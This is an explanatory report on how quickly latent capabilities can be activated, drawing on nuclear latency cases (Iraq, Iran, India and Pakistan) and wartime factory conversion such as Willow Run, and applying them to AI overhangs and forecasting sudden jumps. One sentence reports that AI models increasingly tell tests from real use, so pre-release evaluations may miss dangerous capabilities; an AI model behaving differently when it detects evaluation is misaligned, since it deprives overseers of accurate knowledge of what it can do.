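# How fast latent capabilities can be put to use after a decision, and how sudden jumps in AI are forecast

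## What latent capability and sudden jumps are

A latent capability is something that a state, a company or an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do with what it already has, but is not doing. People who forecast AI need to know how long it takes to get such a capability working after the decision to use it. They also need to know whether outsiders who expected a steady rise would see a sudden jump if a large stock of unused capability came into use at once. Scholars of nuclear weapons have worked on the question of timing for decades, because governments want to know how long they would have if a rival decided to build them.

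### Three examples

A state that can enrich uranium for power stations has much of what it would need to make material for a bomb. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan could all make such material, and few if any foreign observers think any of them has a weapons programme.

A car plant could use its presses, suppliers and trained workers to make aircraft. Ford applied its car-making methods to bombers at Willow Run in the Second World War.

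An AI model can have a skill that its users have not brought out. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level of one of these games. OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels after OpenAI switched on two settings in the software around it. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed long sessions.

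In each case, the capability alone does not show what its owner intends. Pilat (2014), in *Report of a Workshop on Nuclear Latency*, makes this point about latent states, which have many or all of the technologies, materials and skills for a bomb but no working weapon. One workshop participant distinguished latency from hedging, in which a state also does some of the weapons work in advance. Pilat also notes that a state relying on latency would have to keep exercising its people and plants to maintain the capability, rather than simply mothball them.

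People most often get the "with what it already has" part of the definition wrong. The political scientist Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines nuclear latency as how quickly a state could build a weapon from its present technology if it chose to. He complains that other scholars instead measured whether a state had the general industry to eventually support a programme of its own. One such index, which counted things like car manufacture and acid production, put Trinidad and Tobago ahead of North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea tested a bomb.

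### From the decision to working use

Putting a latent capability to use takes five steps: deciding, gathering inputs, assembling them, testing the result and scaling up. Activation time runs from the decision to the first working use. Deliberation beforehand and scaling up afterwards need separate figures because either can take longer than activation.

When steps must happen one after another, their times add up, but steps that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. The table shows a car company that switches to making aircraft parts, using only invented numbers.

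| Step | Weeks (invented) | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 5 | nothing |
| Gathering inputs: new tools | 20 | the decision |
| Gathering inputs: aluminium | 12 | the decision |
| Gathering inputs: retrained workers | 8 | the decision |
| Assembling the production line | 6 | all the inputs |
| Testing | 4 | the finished line |
| Scaling up to full output | 40 | a successful test |

The company can gather its inputs in parallel, so the activation time is

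$$\max(20, 12, 8) + 6 + 4 = 30 \text{ weeks.}$$

Doing one thing at a time would take 50 weeks. Halving the training time would not speed up the project, because the workers would just wait longer for their tools. Halving the time for the tools would save eight weeks rather than ten, because the aluminium would then be the slowest item. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, states that this path determines the earliest date the whole project can finish.

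A company that had bought all three inputs before deciding would need only ten weeks. Hedging like this shortens the timetable, so two actors with the same factories can have very different activation times.

Real estimates depend on the same distinctions. Sagan reviews a 1977 study in which Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated that nine states with access to bomb material would need one year to build a first weapon, assuming the four remaining steps ran in parallel. For states that would first have to build a plant to extract plutonium, the team estimated four years, the time needed to build the plant, and again assumed the other steps ran in parallel. Sagan objects that the team never explained how a state could make plutonium metal before the plant supplying the plutonium was working. At least one step would have to wait for the plant, so four years is too short by the team's own figures.

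Urgency also shortens the work, but by less than a quarter according to a 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues, which Sagan also reviews. The study broke a uranium weapons project into 196 tasks and estimated that six weapons would take about 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 in a crash programme. Sagan doubts both figures. The study was modelled on American experience, so its estimates could be too short for a less competent state and too long for one that skipped American standards of testing. It also left out any work done secretly in advance.

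### First use, use at scale and time to respond

The hypothetical car company makes its first working part 30 weeks after the decision and reaches full output only after 70 weeks. The first figure matters when a single unit can have an effect, as one crude bomb may in a crisis. For aircraft parts, the second figure matters, because a single part makes no difference.

In *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today?*, Albright (2024) writes that Iran, as of January 2024, could make a few crude nuclear weapons in about six months, but by most assessments would need a few years to produce missile warheads regularly.

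Breakout time is the time an actor would need to get from a permitted or declared position to a forbidden capability. In nuclear policy, the term often has a narrower meaning. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) defines it as the time to produce enough material for one bomb, and warns that people regularly mistake this for the longer time needed to build the bomb. A breakout time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which step it ends at.

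Other governments do not get the whole of the breakout time, because they can act only once they have noticed something. What remains after detection is the response window:

$$\text{response window} = \text{breakout time} - \text{time until detection.}$$

In Albright's six-month case, Iran could start with the work that is easy to hide and wait until month four to divert its uranium, the step inspectors would probably notice. This order wouldn't make Iran any faster, but it would leave other countries less than two months to respond.

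### How developers train and run an AI model

A current AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. Developers feed the model examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. The first round, pre-training, lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

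Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward the good answers. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and it also takes compute, meaning processing power. With more compute, the model can work through more intermediate steps before answering. Finally, engineers wrap the model in a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

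The later stages can cost very little compared with the whole. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning one of its models with the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues also find that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Much of what a model can do therefore depends on work that a developer can do after pre-training at modest expense, and a developer who has not yet done that work may have a model with a skill they don't know about.

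### Three overhangs in AI

An overhang is unused skill, compute or knowledge that could produce a fast gain once it is put to use. In AI, the word covers at least three kinds of unused resource, and each requires a different action to put it to use.

**Unelicited skill** is something a model can do that nobody has yet got it to do. Elicitation means bringing the skill out through better instructions, tools or a little further training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the organisation behind the puzzle test, reports that a newer OpenAI model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.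 Whether that is hidden skill is debatable, since a harness with better memory supplies something the bare model lacks. It counts as latent here because a user could get it by changing the software, without a new model.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "overhang" more broadly, to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. On the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. This is weaker evidence of unused capability than it looks, because the figure measures the model's effort rather than its results, and some users may have easier questions. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in people using its product more.

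**Finished but unreleased models.** A company can train a model without releasing it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish internal deployment, for the developer's own use, from external deployment to customers or the public. They mention an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. In this case, the developer already knows about the skill and has elicited it. To make it available, the developer still has to decide to release the model and have enough chips to serve its users.

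**Compute not used for research.** An AI company splits its chips between serving customers and developing better models. The chips it could move to research, but hasn't, are also a stock. Writers use "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" for several other things. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world with enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Taboo compute overhang*, also on LessWrong, concludes that the terms have no agreed definition, and that what matters for a forecast is how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted. In this report, the terms refer to the difference between the hardware a lab uses for research and the hardware it could use for research.

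### What counts as a jump

A jump, or discontinuity, is a departure above a past trend. Fast progress alone does not qualify: if a quantity has doubled every year for ten years and doubles again, nothing has jumped. One measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{observed level} - \text{level on the old trend}}{\text{yearly rise on the old trend}}$$

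As an invented example, if a score has risen 10 points a year and then rises 50 in a single year, the extra 40 points equal four years of progress at the earlier rate. For a quantity that grows by doubling, the extra progress is counted in doublings. If it normally doubles every year, a sixteenfold rise in one year is four doublings, three more than expected, which equals three extra years of progress.

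All of this requires measuring the same thing each time. TNW describes how a comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage, although the scores came from different harnesses (the software used to run the models on the test). With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large increase, but about 37 points of the widely reported gap came from the change of harness.

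Even an honest measurement leaves open what has jumped.

- A jump in capability is a sudden change in what the actor or the model can do.
- A jump in effects is a sudden change in the world. It may come long after the capability, or follow from a capability that crept up slowly.
- A jump in what outsiders know is a sudden correction of their beliefs. The capability may have been growing smoothly all along, as with Iraq's nuclear programme, which outsiders discovered after the 1991 Gulf War to be much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated.

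Forecasters often conflate technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement over AI timelines to forecasters having different targets in mind. They want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, and they consider outsiders' guesses about how far labs have automated their own research far less reliable than measurements inside the labs. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests before release could miss a dangerous capability.

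### Jumps with and without a stock

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI company doubles its research compute every year and gives research one-fifth of its chips. One weekend it moves research up to four-fifths. Research compute quadruples overnight, which is two years of growth at the old rate, and nobody has built a chip. If the company spreads the same shift over four years, research compute grows about 2.8-fold a year instead of twofold, and an observer sees a steeper line with no step in it. Whether a stock causes a jump therefore depends on its size relative to a normal year's growth and on how fast its owner can release it, which is where activation time comes back in. (The jump here is in an input to research. How much capability it would buy is a separate and harder question.)

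Sometimes a latent capability lacks a necessary part, and no decision can put it to use until that part exists. In the hardware overhang that AI Impacts describes, the hardware already exists when the software is developed, so a great many powerful AI systems would probably follow soon after the first.

Jumps can also happen when there is no latent capability to draw on. One cause is a threshold effect, in which a small change in an input near a critical value produces a large change in the outcome. For example, if an employer will give a job to a machine only when it gets 95 out of 100 cases right, an improvement from 94 to 96 moves the entire job to the machine, although its capability has hardly changed.

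Feedback is another route to a sudden jump. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the hypothesis that AI systems able to do AI research would develop better systems, which would develop better ones still. Software improvements might be enough to sustain this on existing hardware, which would answer sceptics' objection that new chips take too long to build. When a jump comes from using a stock of existing resources, the size of the stock limits the jump. For example, a company that gives research one-fifth of its chips can multiply its research compute by at most five. Feedback has no such limit at the start, so the size of the jump is much harder to forecast.

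## Case histories of nuclear latency

Sagan asked how quickly governments with different levels of nuclear expertise could build a weapon if they chose to. He reviewed the attempts to answer this and concluded that no general measure of latency would work. Two states at the same technical level will probably take different lengths of time, because they differ in urgency, competence and what they want to build.

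Outside observers often say that Japan could have nuclear weapons within six months to a year. After North Korea's first test in 2006, an internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years. That estimate included building a new reactor, a larger plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. The observers presumably had something much cruder in mind.

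How long a state needs to build a nuclear weapon also depends on where it starts. Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated one year for states holding bomb material, four years for those with only a reactor, and at least six for those with no nuclear industry. Robert Harney's team estimated about four years to a first weapon for a state that already had a prototype enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction.

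Those are engineering estimates, but in 2005 the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied real programmes. Of the 18 countries that had taken an interest in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, seven had reached production, after an average of 14 years. For plutonium extraction, 13 of 19 countries had done so, after an average of ten years. Sagan likes the inclusion of failed programmes but distrusts the averages, because they mix rich industrial states with poor ones. Governments have also tightened export controls since the early programmes, so newcomers today face additional obstacles.

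Counts of latent states can exaggerate how many are close to a bomb and still miss one that is. Stephen Meyer found 34 latent states in 1982, and Richard Stoll, updating Meyer's data, found 48 in 1992. But Stoll had also loosened a rule. Meyer required a state to have uranium deposits, while Stoll assumed that any state could buy uranium. Stoll's list still left out North Korea, which had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor.

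### Simulating the time to a weapon

Researchers at Texas A&M University tried to make these estimates repeatable. Their tool, described in *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, uses a stochastic Petri net, a network of dependent activities whose durations vary at random within estimated ranges. Running the network many times gives a spread of finishing times instead of a single date.

The randomness changes the average as well as the spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tasks run in parallel and that each is equally likely to take 6 months or 12, independently of the other. Each takes 9 months on average. The next step has to wait for the slower task, though, and in three cases out of four at least one of them takes 12 months:

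$$0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 6 = 10.5 \text{ months.}$$

An analyst who calculates the critical path from average task durations gets an estimate of 9 months, which is too short. The error grows as more uncertain tasks run in parallel.

The tool assumes that the state has already decided to build a weapon, and that the analyst knows the possible routes and can estimate how long each activity takes. Those routes and durations are most of what outsiders don't know about a secret programme. The researchers checked the tool against the American, Pakistani and South African programmes. All three produced working weapons, so the checks provide little evidence of how the tool would perform on a programme that stalls.

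One result is that A. Q. Khan, who brought centrifuge technology to Pakistan, changed the country's route to a weapon but may have had very little effect on how long it took. Another is that each of the three options the researchers examined for new fuel facilities in South Korea shortened the time to a weapon, with commercial enrichment shortening it the most. Comparisons like the South Korean one are probably the best use of the tool, because a mistake in a shared assumption affects all the options and partly cancels out.

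### Work stored in enriched uranium

Much of the work towards a bomb can be finished before anyone decides to build one. Arms-control analysts commonly publish figures close to these for the share of the enrichment effort that a state has already spent, counting from natural uranium to weapons-grade uranium at about 90%:

| Enrichment level | Share of the effort already spent |
|---|---|
| Fuel for power stations, 3.5 to 5% | about 70% |
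| 20% | about 90% |
| 60% | about 99% |

The shares rise steeply at the start because only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is useful. At 20% enrichment, one atom in five is useful, and most of the unwanted atoms are already gone.

The shares in the table apply to a stock large enough for a bomb, so a few grams enriched to 60% do not put a state 99% of the way there. They are shares of effort, and how long the remaining effort takes depends on how many working machines the state has. The table also leaves out building the weapon, which is a separate job.

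### Iraq's crash programme of 1990

Iraq's government ordered a rush to build a bomb from material it already held. It had been trying to make its own bomb material since the early 1980s, turning to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its French-built research reactor in June 1981. Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the enrichment programme, later told inspectors it could not have gone ahead without the attack. In 1988 the government formally decided to build weapons and aimed to have the first by the summer of 1991.

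Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the program involved some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion over ten years. Even so, when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its main enrichment plant was at least a year behind schedule and could not be expected to deliver its first planned batch before 1992.

In mid-August 1990, Iraq's leadership ordered a shortcut to a nuclear weapon. The plan was to extract highly enriched uranium from the country's research reactor fuel, enrich part of it further, and have a weapon within six months, by about February 1991. The fuel was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons.

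Allied bombing stopped the work in mid-January, five months after the order, when the programme was several months behind schedule. According to *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the engineers were only ready to begin recovering the uranium from the fuel. Inspectors later found no evidence of practical progress on the planned small enrichment plant, and Iraq seems to have counted on foreign help for the plant's key parts. The weapon design was incomplete. The plan to put a weapon on a missile was further behind, since the early 1991 weapon design was too large for Iraq's existing missile and a larger missile would not have been ready until 1993.

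How close was Iraq? The published answers differ enormously.

| Who made the estimate | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's leadership, August 1990 | 6 months | One weapon from the diverted fuel |
| Experts familiar with the inspections | 6 to 24 months | One workable device, if Iraq seized the fuel and concentrated on speed |
| Albright | About 10 to 16 months from the order, at the earliest | One device from the crash programme |
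| Iraqi scientists | About 28 months from the order, at the earliest | One assembled device from the crash programme |
| Davis and Kay | 18 to 30 months | Enough home-made material for a bomb, with no weapon built |
| Weapon designers from four nuclear states, April 1992 | A delay of at least 3 years | A working bomb, if Iraq had kept to its broad long-term programme |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates arises because they cover different routes and end points. The designers who met in 1992 were judging the long-term programme. They could hardly have judged the crash programme, because inspectors learned of it only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in August 1995.

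Even for the crash programme alone, estimates range from six months to more than two years, in this case because information was missing. A policy report from The Washington Institute describes inspectors who lacked the relevant documents, got inconsistent answers from the Iraqis, and did not know where the programme's bottlenecks were. Without that knowledge, nobody could work out the critical path.

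Iraq's six-month target looks like a political deadline rather than an engineering forecast. The work would have taken at least 1.7 times as long as the target by Albright's dates, and nearly five times as long by the Iraqi scientists' own date. Both figures assume that Iraq would have solved its remaining technical problems, which nobody can verify.

Iraq's position after the war shows how much the time needed to build a bomb depends on access to fissile material. The CIA thought that Iraq, if freed from sanctions and inspections, would need five to seven years to produce enough fissile material for a bomb. Albright thought that smuggled material could cut this to less than a year, or to a few weeks if Iraq had already finished every other component.

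### Iran from the 2015 agreement to November 2026

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers explicitly aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, but not to build the weapon itself. They wanted it to be at least a year, up from an estimated two to three months. The agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of uranium, and capped enrichment at 3.67%. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* contrasts that cap with the 60% that Iran later reached and the 90% needed for a bomb.

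The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits step by step. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026), by October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Yet until mid-2024, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed to produce a testable device. The time needed to produce the uranium had fallen sharply, but the time needed to build a working weapon had probably fallen much less.

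The better-known American estimates cover both making the material and building a bomb. Before the 12-day war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, US agencies thought Iran would need about three to six months to do both. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reported both figures in May 2026, citing unnamed sources. It also reported that the later estimate had not changed after two months of a second war.

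Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*, which summarises the same Reuters reporting, is inconsistent about what would take three to six months. It first gives that as the time to produce the material alone, but later quotes the sources as giving it for both the material and the bomb. Neither range includes the time to build a missile warhead, which most assessments put years away, according to Albright's 2024 account.

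The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating but lengthened the estimate by only about six months, probably because Iran's stock of enriched uranium survived. The IAEA could not account for some 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Almost all the work of enriching that uranium for bombs is already done, so Iran could finish it with a far smaller plant than it needed to make the stock.

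Brewer, formerly the senior US analyst on Iran's programme, gave a similar explanation for the unchanged estimate of May 2026. Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that he said the recent American strikes had not focused on nuclear targets and the material was probably too deep for American bombs to reach.

The true time may be longer. Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and Albright told Reuters that this makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that the loss of air defences leaves Iran less able to protect its nuclear sites if it rushes for a bomb. That could prevent Iran from finishing, but it does not change how long the work itself would take.

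By November 2026 outsiders knew even less about Iran's uranium. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, describes an IAEA report of 13 November which states that the agency still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or find some 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025.

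The IAEA also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days after the IAEA report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that Iran was "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

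None of this is evidence that Iran is building a bomb. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November 2026 that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. But the loss of inspections could shorten the response window even if the bombing lengthened the breakout time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dash for a bomb once took four months and inspectors would have noticed it after one, leaving other governments three months to respond. If a dash now takes ten months but nobody notices for nine months, they have only one.

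All of these estimates also start from a decision that, as far as anyone outside knows, Iran has not made. Iranian officials threatened to build a bomb during the regional war that began in 2023. Brewer finds that when Iran's position worsened in 2024, its leaders quietly moved the weapon-related work forward instead of rushing to finish. They probably feared that a visible rush would provoke an attack, but Iran was attacked anyway. Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, describes an extensive debate in Iran over the past year about whether the old policy still makes sense. We cannot predict the outcome of that debate from an activation time.

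### The tests of May 1998

India and Pakistan show how quickly a country can test nuclear weapons once the earlier work is done. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. A new government that favoured an open nuclear force took office in March 1998, and India tested again on 11 May, less than two months later. Pakistan carried out its first tests 17 days after that, on 28 May.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons 17 days after India began its tests in May 1998, which is too little time to build a bomb from scratch. Pakistan had started its weapons programme in 1972 and had prepared tunnels for a test long before 1998. India was ready to test in 1995 but held back after American satellites spotted the preparations. By 1998, both governments had the material, the devices and the sites. They mostly still needed to make a political decision and complete the final preparations.

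The measured time depends heavily on when the clock starts. Pakistan tested 17 days after India did, and 26 years after starting its own programme. Only the 17 days resemble an activation time, and they can't be used to estimate how long a state like Iran would take, because it would still have to build a device. They also measure the time to a test, not to a usable force.

American intelligence agencies gave no warning of the Indian tests, even though they had detected test preparations three years earlier. When little work remains, outsiders have little to detect and may have no time to respond.

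### Hymans on why later projects took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that bomb projects have become slower, even though the science is older and the equipment more widely available. In *Botching the Bomb*, a 2012 essay in Foreign Affairs, he counted seven states that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All of them succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched projects after 1970, only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average.

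Hymans mostly blames management. Many of the later projects belonged to regimes where one ruler governs through personal favour and few institutions can check him. Such rulers interfere in technical work and reward loyalty over competence, which drives out or demoralises the scientists a project depends on. Sagan, discussing an earlier version of the argument, cites Romania, where the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, ran the programme and chose scientists largely by whether they would promote her for a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

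Sagan calls Hymans's approach promising but raises two cases that don't fit it well. North Korea is the kind of badly run personal regime Hymans describes, yet it made its own bomb material under sanctions and tested devices in 2006 and 2009. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was corrupt, and fear led its officials to exaggerate their progress, but its programme was much closer to a weapon than the CIA had believed.

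Iraq's history offers some support to both men. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official, told Albright that the head of one enrichment group had boasted of a result, failed to produce it when challenged, and then blamed a rival. That is the kind of dysfunction Hymans has in mind. But the same group later made steady progress with centrifuges once German experts were helping it. If foreign help can speed up a badly managed project that much, export controls that restrict it may account for some of the slowdown since 1970.

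Hymans has argued that controls on nuclear supplies are becoming less useful. Sagan replies that Hymans relied on Stoll's list of latent states, which assumes that any state can get uranium. Differences in urgency may also explain why later projects were slower. The early projects include crash efforts during the Second World War and the first years of the Cold War, while some later governments were only developing the ability to build a weapon in case they wanted one in the future.

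The perfect record before 1970 also depends on which projects count as dedicated. Egypt started a weapons programme in the 1960s, according to Sagan, but President Nasser gave it little money or priority, partly because an ally of his chief rival ran it. Egypt never got a bomb, so it cannot be among Hymans's seven. Including half-hearted efforts like this one would lower the early success rate.

The difference between seven years and 17 is large enough that it probably reflects something real. It is much less clear how much of it comes from bad management, because the later states also tended to be poorer, faced stricter controls, and were sometimes bombed.

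### Few cases, many of them interrupted

Hymans's later average is based on three projects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they took 8, 15 and 28 years, for an average of 17. Leaving out the slowest would lower the average to 11.5, and leaving out the fastest would raise it to 21.5. Forecasters should not put much weight on an average that can change by about five years when one country is left out.

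Unfinished projects are also hard to use as evidence. Iraq's crash programme ran for five months without producing a weapon, which directly shows only that the activation time was longer than five months. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Dropping it loses information, and counting it as a failure mistakes the effect of the bombing for an engineering problem. Estimates of how much longer the programme needed rely on experts' reconstructions, which is why the figures in the table differ so much.

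Some nuclear programmes are more likely to be interrupted than others. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 because it expected the reactor to produce plutonium for weapons, and Iran's advanced programme prompted the attack of 2025. If states that seem close to a bomb are the most likely to be attacked, some of the fastest dashes will be missing from the record, and the completed cases will make activation look slower than it would be for a state left alone. Secret projects that failed may never have been discovered, which would bias the record in the other direction.

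The cases are not independent. Sagan notes that every nuclear state had some outside help, and that even the American and Soviet programmes drew on German scientists, allied scientists and spies. Khan's network later sold bomb designs and nuclear technology abroad. A country that buys a bomb design has less work left to do, so the time it takes to build a weapon partly reflects work another country did years earlier.

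## Case histories of factories that changed over

Factories that switch to a new product are easier to time than nuclear programmes, which governments hide and rivals interrupt. Factory records give the dates of the contract and the first finished unit, and monthly output shows how long the factory then took to reach large scale. Few of the nuclear cases cover that last stage.

### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

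In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft a year. American manufacturers could then make at most 15,000 and still built each one largely by hand, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter in the official history of the US Army Air Forces.

In January 1941 Ford's manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, which had designed the B-24 heavy bomber and hoped to make one a day. Sherman and Shackman describe in *Willow Run's Glory Days* how he spent the night in his hotel sketching a plant that would finish one an hour. He thought it would cost $200 million and need 100,000 workers.

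The dates below come mostly from *Chronology*, a published timeline of the plant and its housing. The output figures come from Sherman and Shackman.

| Date | Event | Months since the letter of intent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1941 | The Army sends Ford a letter of intent | 0 |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 2 |
| November 1941 | Production work begins | 9 |
| 10 September 1942 | Ford finishes its first B-24 | 19 |
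| January 1943 | 31 aircraft in the month | 23 |
| June 1943 | 190 aircraft in the month | 28 |
| March 1944 | 453 aircraft in the month | 37 |

The activation time was therefore about 19 months, and reaching the peak took another 18. The famous rate of one bomber an hour counts only the 468 working hours that month. Counting all hours, the plant finished one about every 98 minutes. The official history gives the peak as 428 bombers, in August 1944. The two counts may treat kits differently, since Ford shipped 1,893 sets of parts for other companies to assemble, in addition to 6,791 complete bombers.

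William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors (GM) who led the government's production effort, expected much the same timetable. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, he thought it would take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. This is a popular account written long afterwards, so retelling may have simplified his forecast.

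Willow Run was not especially slow to start up, though critics nicknamed it "Willit Run?". It took about 17 months from the start of construction to the first acceptable aircraft, and about 35 months to full operation. The official history gives averages of 18 and 31 months for new aircraft assembly plants, but those averages include fighter plants, which started up faster than bomber plants like Willow Run.

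### What held the bombers up

Ford first had to turn a hand-built aircraft into one that it could mass-produce. Consolidated fitted the main parts of each B-24 individually and had no proper blueprints. Ford put 900 people to work day and night designing tools, and the bomber eventually needed more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies, as many as Ford would need for eight or nine changes of car model. Ford's engineers also redesigned some parts, such as a landing-gear pivot held together by nearly a hundred welds, which they replaced with three large castings.

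Machine tools were scarce everywhere. Most came from about 200 small firms, according to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence research institute in Washington. Buyers waited six to 12 months for the tools, yet often ordered them only after the main contract was final, when they needed them immediately.

By early 1942, workers could find no rooms to rent within fifteen miles of the plant. The government announced 6,000 permanent homes in May 1942, cut the number to 2,500 in August and switched to temporary housing in October. The first public dormitories opened in February 1943, five months after the plant's first bomber. Ford had 37,133 workers by then, so the shortage did not stop it from hiring, though it may have made workers harder to keep.

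The government also kept changing the aircraft. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford, the museum that Ford founded, explains that the company's methods depended on a fixed design, so every modification meant costly work on the assembly line. Wanek counts 372 changes to the initial design, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. In one day, 37,000 people on nine-hour shifts work almost that many hours, so the delay must have come mainly from stopped lines and a shortage of people who could alter the tools. Ford reduced the disruption by building aircraft in batches and saving design changes for the next batch.

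Official views of Ford's management differed. A Senate committee investigated in early 1943 and decided that the plant compared favourably with others. Ford agreed in April to move some of the work to subcontractors, but by August the Army Air Forces were confronting the company over missed schedules. In September the Army's procurement command seriously suggested that the government take over the plant's management. The War Department chose to apply pressure instead, and according to the official history, this had some effect. Output more than doubled between June 1943 and March 1944, but tools, training and subcontracting were also improving over those months, so the pressure does not explain all of the increase.

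None of these histories measures how many months of delay each problem caused. Tooling was probably the main cause of delay for the first aircraft. The official history found that a new aircraft-engine plant took 23 months to reach full operation. It found that converting an existing car-engine factory took about as long, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new plant took to build.

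A later changeover at Willow Run was fast because the new owner already knew how to make the product. After a fire at its transmission factory in 1953, GM acquired the site and began making automatic transmissions there after a twelve-week conversion. Ford, by contrast, did not yet know how to make bombers in 1941.

### How quickly Detroit really switched

The car industry is popularly said to have switched from cars to weapons within months of Pearl Harbor, and the dates after December 1941 fit this account well. The government stopped passenger-car production at the end of January 1942, and by June about 66% of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work. Wanek puts the share of the industry focused on defence at 95% by July.

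But much of the preparation came earlier. British and French orders had been funding new American aircraft factories since 1939, and the official history estimates that they brought the production peak forward by as much as a year. By October 1941, Wanek finds, the car companies planned to do 62% of their defence work in new government-funded plants and the rest in converted ones. Much of what looks like conversion was therefore new construction, and it was still unfinished when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. None of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft by then.

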